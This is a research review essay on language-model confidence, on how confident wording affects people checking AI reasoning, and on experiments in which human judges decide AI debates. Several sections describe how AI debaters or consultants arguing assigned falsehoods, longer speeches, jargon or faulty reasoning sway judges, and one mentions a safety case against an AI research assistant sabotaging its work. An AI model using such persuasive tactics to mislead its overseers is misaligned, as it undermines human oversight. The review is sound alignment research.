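### Confidence rises on both sides of a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) arranged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model that gave it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100.

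The models' average bet on winning was 72.9 after the opening speeches, before either model had seen the other's case. It rose to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the final speeches. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%, so at least one of them had to be badly overconfident.

A strong model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. In another control, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet started at 50.0, rose to 55.8 after the rebuttals and ended at 57.1. The last increase was not statistically significant, but the overall rise was.

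Telling the models the odds removed the overconfidence at the start, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. But the models could have repeated the number in their instructions, so this doesn't show that they had become better at judging their chances. The later rise in confidence is more informative, because each model faced its own copy and the average should have stayed at 50% however well the two sides argued.

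The experiment can't show what caused the rise. By the final round, a model had written more speeches, read more of its opponent's and answered the betting question more often, and there was no comparison group that only answered the question again. In another version, models were prompted to consider why their opponent might win, and the average bet rose by only 3 points, so part of the usual rise may come from concentrating on one side of the case. The bets are also an imperfect measure of probability, because models were prompted to think of them as dollar amounts.

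These bets measure confidence in winning, which is different from confidence that a claim is true. A lawyer can expect to win a case without believing the client is innocent. The researchers assigned the sides, and the policy motions had no known right answer. They couldn't establish who had won, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes reached different verdicts on the same debate. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, were from early 2025 or before, and current models may behave differently.

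Two newer experiments, though not direct replications, help show how debate affects confidence in answers that could be right or wrong. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Their confidence rose sharply when they agreed on a final answer, and a model that defended its original answer did not become less confident. But the debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence, so some of the extra confidence after a debate may be justified.

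*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined debates about whether evidence supports a claim. Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being correct. Answers given at 90–100% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers given at 60–70%. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% in the first round, before the debate, to 61% in the second. In this experiment, confidence was already a poor guide to correctness, and debate mostly left it that way, though it may have improved it slightly.

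### Holding on to an answer and giving way to criticism

Other experiments show that a model's confidence can also fall too far. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. After the model chose, the researchers sent a second message with advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and invited it to change its answer. They invented the other model so that they could control the advice. They measured confidence from the probabilities Gemma assigned to the two answers, adjusted to match its accuracy, rather than asking it to state a number.

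In half of the conditions, the researchers hid the model's first answer before asking again. Gemma changed its answer 33% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13% when it was visible. When the second message contained no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right if its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high if it was visible. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma was no more reluctant to change it than when it was hidden. This agrees with the result of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, although the two groups measured confidence differently.

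Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer A, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses B. The adviser is 7/3 times as likely to choose B if B is right as if A is right, so the odds on A should fall to 12 to 7. The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have by this kind of calculation. In the example, a drop that large would leave it 37% confident in A, so it would switch to B. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy is worthless when there are two options, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless it was at least 77% confident.

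In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its earlier answer, so both errors can occur at once. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer after contrary advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The errors partly cancelled out, leaving its final confidence in its first answer about 9 points too high. Larger models, including GPT-4o, showed both errors. For o1-preview, the researchers could confirm only the tendency to keep a visible answer, because they had no access to its probabilities.

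Disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence, while the debaters grew more confident after reading their opponents' arguments. The debaters had to defend an assigned side, but Gemma was invited to change its mind. This difference may matter more than the disagreement itself, though neither experiment tested this.

### Comparing the causes with those in witnesses

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model uses its visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that led to it. This somewhat resembles Wells and Bradfield's explanation of the feedback effect, in which witnesses work out how sure they must have been from what they know now. But the models became surer just from seeing the choice attributed to them, without the praise that made people surer in the witness experiments.

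Witnesses and models also seem to respond to feedback in opposite ways. Praise raises witnesses' confidence more than criticism lowers it, whereas Gemma reacted far too strongly to disagreement and about correctly to agreement. The comparison is rough, because the witnesses were recalling their past confidence, while researchers measured Gemma's current confidence. Still, someone predicting Gemma's behavior from the witness research would have expected it to react more strongly to agreement than to disagreement.

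Doing a task may also teach people something about their own performance that models don't learn. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and four chatbots predicted their scores on several tasks and estimated them again afterwards. Both groups were overconfident at first, but only the people's estimates moved closer to their real scores afterwards. Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had recognised 14. The researchers collected the data over two years, so the results include older models.

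Perhaps the biggest difference is that feedback can change a witness's memory, while a conversation normally changes only the text a model is working from. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it no advice, its excess confidence disappeared.

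## How a confident tone affects people checking AI reasoning

People who use AI models seldom see a confidence score. They judge a model's confidence from wording such as "definitely" or "this may suggest". But a model can use confident wording whether or not its answer is right. Someone checking a model's reasoning could in principle ignore the tone and look for mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people do this, and whether a confident tone makes them trust the model more.

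### Planted errors in three tones

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each checked one moral judgement. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was flawless. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

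The researchers also varied the tone at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions were almost the same length. Readers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

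| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers were about ten percentage points less likely to report an error when the tone was confident than when it was hedged. This difference was statistically significant, but the effects of tone on agreement and trust were not.

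These percentages appear to include people who read flawless reasoning, because they average 46%, whereas readers of flawed reasoning reported an error about 58% of the time. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But fewer false alarms probably don't explain all of it, because Park and colleagues found the largest drop for reasoning with a missing step.

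Readers of the confident version reported fewer errors without trusting the model measurably more, which is unsurprising because the expected change in average trust is tiny. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, and those who reported one gave 1.99. If missing an error is what keeps trust high, ten more missed errors per hundred readers would raise the average by only about 0.11 points. The difference between the hedged and confident versions was 0.14 points, too small to tell apart from chance in this study. A confident tone may leave most readers' trust unchanged while leading a few to rely on reasoning they would otherwise have rejected.

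In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A company that only surveyed its users' trust could easily miss the effect of a confident tone on how carefully they check the AI's reasoning.

### Which errors readers missed

The kind of error and the verdict each made more difference than the tone. Half of the verdicts matched the label annotators had given the situation, and half were the opposite. Most readers seem to have shared the annotators' views, since they agreed much more with the matching verdicts.

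| Reasoning | Reported an error, all readers | Verdict matched the annotators | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 16% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 51% | 78% |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but not to a missing step. They may also have thought some missing steps were too obvious to need stating, which wouldn't really be careless. The weakness is still worrying because missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models.

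When readers saw a verdict that went against the annotators' view, they reported more errors whether or not the reasoning was flawed. Reports rose by 17 to 27 percentage points for flawed reasoning and by 23 points for flawless reasoning, so readers became more suspicious but not much better at telling the two apart. Many seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning.

Moral judgements are an unusual test because they have no agreed right answer and most readers have an opinion before they see the reasoning. Someone who asks a model about a drug interaction may have no opinion to compare with the answer. The experiment also asked everyone directly whether there was an error. Ordinary users get no such reminder, so they may check less carefully whatever the tone.

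### The gap between a model's confidence and a reader's belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants AI answers to factual questions that most readers could not answer themselves. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the models' internal probabilities and did not show to participants.

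People who read the models' usual explanations rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, little better than chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this error depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, since they included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of those questions right.

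In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. People's estimates rose at each step. They also rose with the length of the explanation, from a bare statement (about 9 words) to a short explanation to a long one (typically about 115 words for GPT-3.5). But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation (54%) than after a bare statement (57%).

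Wording strongly affected what people believed in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but had no measurable effect on trust in the one by Park and colleagues. One likely reason is that people had their own moral opinions but knew little about the factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues also used more direct wording. "I am not sure that the answer is A" expresses doubt about the answer directly, whereas readers can easily overlook "perhaps" in the middle of an argument. Each of their participants also saw 40 answers in different styles, which made the differences in wording more noticeable.

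Explanations can help people somewhat to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% and 54%. Those who saw the answers with a short argument for each accepted 74% and 58%.

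Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full reasoning helped people recognise right answers. But it didn't help them reject wrong ones, which is what someone checking for errors most needs to do. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, to 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

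### When people resist a confident AI

In other experiments, people were not especially impressed by a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account appeared beside a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants knew whether the detector was right 54% or 89% of the time, and gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

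People's ratings were further from the AI's when it was confident, especially when it called an account a lie. They rated these accounts 19 points more truthful than the AI did, on average. When the AI called an account true, they rated it only 5 points less truthful. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to confident verdicts when the detector was accurate.

The result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because a confident verdict is near the end of the scale, which leaves more room to disagree. Suppose someone ignores the AI and rates every account +10. Their rating is 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points from a confident one at −45, although the AI's confidence had no effect on them. Someone who sees a confident accusation at −45 and gives a rating of −20 also differs from the AI by 25 points, but still thinks the account is a lie.

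People would have done better to copy the accurate detector. Alone, it rated a true account above a lie 90% of the time, but the people it advised did so only 76% of the time. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to accuse someone of lying. The detector also gave only a number, without reasons, so people who thought they could spot a liar had little cause to defer to it. They somewhat resemble the mock jurors who distrusted a confident witness with a poor view, except that the jurors had a reason to doubt the witness.

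In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams with AI partners. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 43% before seeing the AI answers to 82% afterwards.

The players paid little attention to the confidence scores. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising their answers. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 55% of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35%, and confidence scores for only 2%. When players followed the scores, they were right 52% of the time. Confidence was also a weak predictor of whether they switched to an AI's answer.

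Explanations seem to have mattered more, even though players cited them in only 4% of decisions. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one game, an AI system agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players trusted the second system's citation more, so they chose its answer, which was correct.

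This study was observational, so something else about the systems that cited clues may have persuaded the players. The players also judged the explanations partly by appearance. They favoured those with quotations and words from the question, which were poorer signs of a correct answer than coherent reasoning.

Unlike participants in most of these experiments, the players had played with the AI systems before and could learn which ones made mistakes. When the two systems disagreed, the teams went from choosing the right answer 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament.

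### Programmers' confidence in their own checks

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured how confident 86 Python programmers were that they had checked AI-written assertions properly. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers saw working functions with these assertions and decided whether each assertion was correct.

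The programmers in this study recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and about the same whether they were right or wrong. Confidence is usually a sign of accuracy in a witness at a first, fair lineup, but it wasn't in these programmers. A manager who asked them how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about which code to check again.

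One function took two lists and returned the numbers that appeared in both, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable, but it required a shared number to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed. Experience with programming, Python or AI models did not predict how well they did.

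Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining what they checked. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Some comments left out part of what the assertion checked, so programmers had to notice an omission, as with Park's missing steps. With these incomplete comments, 54% of judgements were correct, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

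*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same mismatch. After participants had seen an AI's prediction, an explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed at about 49%. Both experiments show that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Neither varied the AI's tone, so they can't show whether confident wording makes people overconfident in their own checks.

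### When tone matters

Tone probably matters most when the reader has little else to go on. People who answered trivia questions in teams had their own knowledge, a second AI answer and some experience of the systems, and they gave confidence scores little weight. People in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had almost none of this, and a phrase such as "I am sure" was enough to change what they believed. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and ways of expressing confidence. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary both the tone and the reader's other information in one experiment.

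Paying attention to tone can sometimes help. Park and colleagues assigned tone at random, so in their study it was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Steyvers and colleagues examined what happens when wording is informative by reanalyzing their second experiment, keeping only people's estimates for answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, perhaps because you can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which other answer is right.

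It's harder to tell how tone affects people outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with AI models. When users replied to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, they questioned or disputed it 29% of the time. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were slightly more likely to ask for support than to dispute it. This is weak evidence about tone, because models may express more uncertainty on difficult questions, where users might question the answer anyway. The records also don't show whether users checked answers elsewhere.

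Biswas and Lin also found that 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The trivia players could compare an AI's citation with the question in front of them, but most people in these conversations had no link to open and would have had to look for a source themselves.

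## How human judges decide AI debates

Park and colleagues found that people who check a single model's reasoning often fail to notice a missing step. In an AI debate, an opposing model has a reason to point out the gap, because it wins if the judge rejects the first model's answer. But the opponent also argues as if it were certain to be right, and in the debates that Prasad and Nguyen arranged, both sides grew more confident of winning as they went on. Debate therefore helps only if judges have a better way to choose between the two models than comparing how sure they sound.

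### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible.

In one of their examples, a model states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can check whether any single number is prime but has no time to check them all. The model must also state how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which determines its count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The model then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks it. A model that lied about the total loses however sure it sounded, because the opponent can always lead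 the judge to a false statement the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time can settle questions in the complexity class NP by checking one model's answer, and questions in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers think it is much larger. They present the result only as an analogy, since real models do not debate perfectly and human judges are less dependable than a computer program.

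Irving and colleagues also ran a small test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, debate would not help a judge decide whether a coin landed heads if nobody showed the judge the coin.

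In most ordinary-language debates, a judge may hear one debater state a fact and the other deny it, with no final number or pixel to check. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater they caught lying, but a judge has to recognise a lie before applying that rule. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule from their experiment.

Some plans for safe AI depend on debate rewarding honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate will not sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that an agent that does well in debate must be mostly honest. The argument allows for some errors, but it fails if judges regularly prefer well-presented falsehoods.

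### Early experiments on reading comprehension

Michael and colleagues recount that in 2020 Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Two later experiments on reading comprehension were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Seeing both arguments did not help other people, who had not read the whole text, choose the right answer more often. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with or without the debate.

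Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but hid the text from the judge completely. Their debaters could quote from it, and the judge could ask them questions. Under these rules, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with AI debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that Khan's human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

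A debater quoting from a hidden text, like one revealing pixels in the image test, can choose misleading evidence but can't invent it, and the opponent can answer with a better passage. Debate may therefore have helped partly by showing judges the relevant lines of the story. A question about medicine or engineering may have no single text that settles it, and the judge may not understand the evidence even after seeing it.

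### Debate and consultancy on unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and gave their debaters no hidden text. Each judge chose the statement that seemed correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side gave three speeches of up to 100 words, and answered again. In the consultancy version, the researchers assigned one copy a true or false statement to defend, and the judge could ask it questions.

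One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement said that Concorde had entered service in 1976 and that a US ban had kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle the matter at once, but a judge who hadn't had only two confident assertions to go on.

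The project involved 507 people. The next table covers the 172 who judged either a debate or a consultancy alone and answered the same question before and after it. The counts of judges were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
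| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence at first | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 68 | 73 |

Debate significantly improved accuracy. Consultancy, in which judges heard one side unopposed, changed more minds than debate did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It raised judges' confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate, without making them more accurate.

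These results show that debate can correct mistakes, but not that it makes judges reliable. Tossing a coin 92 times would give about 46 right answers on average, and 53 or more about one time in eleven. The improvement looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%. Nearly half of its members held a false general belief about the subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and only 20% of those people chose the true statement at first. After the debate, 44% did, which is close to an even split.

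Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something they could use on a related question. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI judges weaker than the debaters benefited less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and these AI judges probably knew many of the facts already.

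### Judges who already hold strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans for their human study, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The pandemic had left many people with firm opinions on such questions, which have checkable answers. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant and cited sources, and judges could question it between speeches.

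Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Much of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who ended 71% of debates and 56% of consultancies with the right answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Sceptical judges were right after 69% of debates and 64% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

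The mainstream group lost more from consultancy even though its members started with slightly more right answers. A general belief that scientists are right about masks isn't enough to work out which of two detailed statements about masks is correct. When a consultant argued against a right answer that these judges had given, they abandoned it 60% of the time. Sceptical judges did so 39% of the time, perhaps because they were readier to doubt an AI system that contradicted them.

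Rahman and colleagues also found that people had limited ability to tell an honest lone AI consultant from a misleading one. Judges of both kinds ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it defended the truth and about 63% of the time when it defended a falsehood.

Consultancy did badly overall partly because the researchers made the consultant defend a falsehood about half the time. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more often, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Many models do better than that on factual questions. Debate has the advantage when the model is wrong. Only 37% of judges had the right answer after hearing a false case alone, compared with 70% after hearing a false case and a true one together.

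### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether a debater can win by arguing in a different style in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Their 369 participants each read one debate about a short detective story, such as the theft of a necklace, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person. The participants never saw the story itself, and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

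In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made some speeches longer, used more specialist language in others, and wrote others with faulty reasoning or a heavy reliance on the speaker's initial framing of the case. They rewrote the true side in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. The facts available to both sides stayed the same, although the longer speeches included one extra supporting reason.

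The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The margin of error runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the overall effect is unlikely to be chance. The first speaker won 67% of debates when the researchers had rewritten the first speaker's arguments, and 50% when they had rewritten the second speaker's. The 8.6 points are half of that 17-point difference, because the calculation averages the help to one side and the harm to the other.

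However, the first speaker won 71% of the debates that the researchers had left unchanged. Rewriting the first speaker's case therefore had no visible benefit, and only second speakers seem to have gained. This may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged the unchanged debates. Even so, the difference between speakers makes 8.6 points a poor guide to what any particular debater would gain.

The separate effects of the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The experiment had too few judges for each kind to show which worked, or whether one worked better than another. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the change won over at least one of six AI judges and lost none. The result therefore applies to rhetoric already selected for being persuasive, so an average speech in the same style might have a smaller effect.

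#### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so judges may have done better on the first pair because those stories were easier.

The AI judges' choices give some support to the idea that order mattered. In the four unchanged debates, the six models picked the first speaker only 9 times out of 24, so the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger. AI judges may have different weaknesses from people, though. A better test would run each debate twice, with a different speaker going first each time.

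#### How few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, 55% of people who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed biased arguing, as did 49% of those who had read an unchanged one. This suggests that many were guessing. Only 30% correctly said which side the biased arguing came from, and 11% correctly named the kind of bias.

People who correctly identified the side using biased rhetoric had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them. They may also have rejected that side for other reasons and then, when asked, remembered it as the biased one. They were about as accurate about the culprit as everyone else (52% against 51%). Being familiar with the kind of rhetoric in the debate didn't help either.

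People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Much of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the other 16 were. In a story about a missing student, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical clues would therefore help only if the right answer depended on them.

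#### What the experiment did not vary

Liu and colleagues told the models not to change how certain the arguments were, so they did not test the effect of stated confidence. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment with human debate judges that varied only how confident a debater sounded. Evidence from outside debate suggests that confidence could matter. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people who never learned whether their advisor was right followed confident advisors much more closely than unsure ones.

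Debate might weaken the effect of confidence on judges, because a judge can't use confidence to choose between two debaters who sound equally sure. Confidence could still mislead the judge if one debater sounded surer than the other, for example if the debater with the true answer admitted a real doubt and the other admitted none. An experiment could test this by showing judges the same debate with each side's arguments worded either confidently or with hedges.

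### Using the judge's confidence as a filter

Even if judges are often wrong, they may know when they are likely to be right. If so, a developer could keep only the verdicts that judges were sure of, regardless of how confident the debaters were.

Carro and colleagues combined verdicts from several of their debate experiments and filtered them by the judges' confidence. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were correct. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74.0%. At a threshold of 85 it was 75.0%, and only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. It follows that about 56% of the verdicts below 85 were correct, so the judges were right more often when they were more confident.

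A developer who used the higher threshold would need to collect between three and four verdicts for every one kept, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong. The most confident witnesses in Brewer and Wells's experiment were right more often, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Carro and colleagues reported no significance test for the filter, and the confident verdicts may have come mostly from easier questions.

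In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy did not rise with confidence, and judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The odds that a judge chose the side with the rewritten arguments rose by 19% with each point of confidence, though this result only just reached significance. Filtering by confidence would not have made the verdicts more accurate, and it might have left a higher proportion that rhetoric had influenced.

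Judges could draw on prior knowledge in only one of the two experiments. Someone who reads about supersonic flight may remember a picture of Concorde, which can make them both surer and more accurate. Judges have no such memories of an invented theft, so their confidence has to come from the debate itself, including its rhetoric. Similarly, feedback changed eyewitnesses' confidence much more when they had guessed than when they had recognised the culprit. Neither debate experiment tested this explanation, and another is possible. Liu and colleagues chose the rival suspect deliberately, picking the innocent person whom the story's readers had most often thought guilty, so many judges may have been sure of the same wrong answer.

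Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence with the Brier score, in which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and considerably worse after consultancies. They were overconfident under both methods, most of all when they were more than 80% sure, and a filter that kept only confident verdicts would keep those.

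Judges became more confident but no more accurate after discussing a debate with each other. Carro and colleagues had 127 judges discuss the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after they had answered. The number who were right went from 80 to 79, while the judges' average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A filter based on confidence after the discussion would therefore probably have worked less well than one based on their first ratings.

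Combining separate verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges, with the judges in each group having read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%). When they gave more weight to confident judges, the result was right in 47 groups (65.3%). Two extra groups are too few to show that the weighting helped, and most of the benefit of voting did not depend on it.

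### How an assigned advocate differs from a witness

An eyewitness usually says what she believes, so on a first, fair test her confidence tends to reflect how well she remembers the culprit. In these debate experiments, though, a model defends whichever answer the researchers assign it. Its confidence is part of the role, as it is for a lawyer who would have argued just as firmly for the other side.

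If debaters express high confidence as often for false answers as for true ones, their confidence is not evidence of which answer is true. A juror who doubts a confident witness can ask what she said at the lineup. A judge cannot do the same with a debater that was assigned its answer, because it made no sincere first statement to compare with its speeches.

However, advocates may not follow their instructions perfectly. Developers train models to be truthful, and a model might argue less well for something it would normally deny. Carro and colleagues worried about this in their 2026 experiment, so they told each debater to stay consistent with its general position, to keep the one with the false statement from drifting towards the truth.

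In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared sincere and insincere arguments. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other disputed questions. They asked each question five times, also reworded it, and kept only the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and defended both their own view and the opposite one.

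All four models won more often when they defended their own view. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could show only that sincerity went with winning, not that lying is harder. Even that link is uncertain, because the judge chose the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of which debater argued for it. If the judge and the debaters shared many moral views, models would win more often with their own view simply because the judge already agreed with it.

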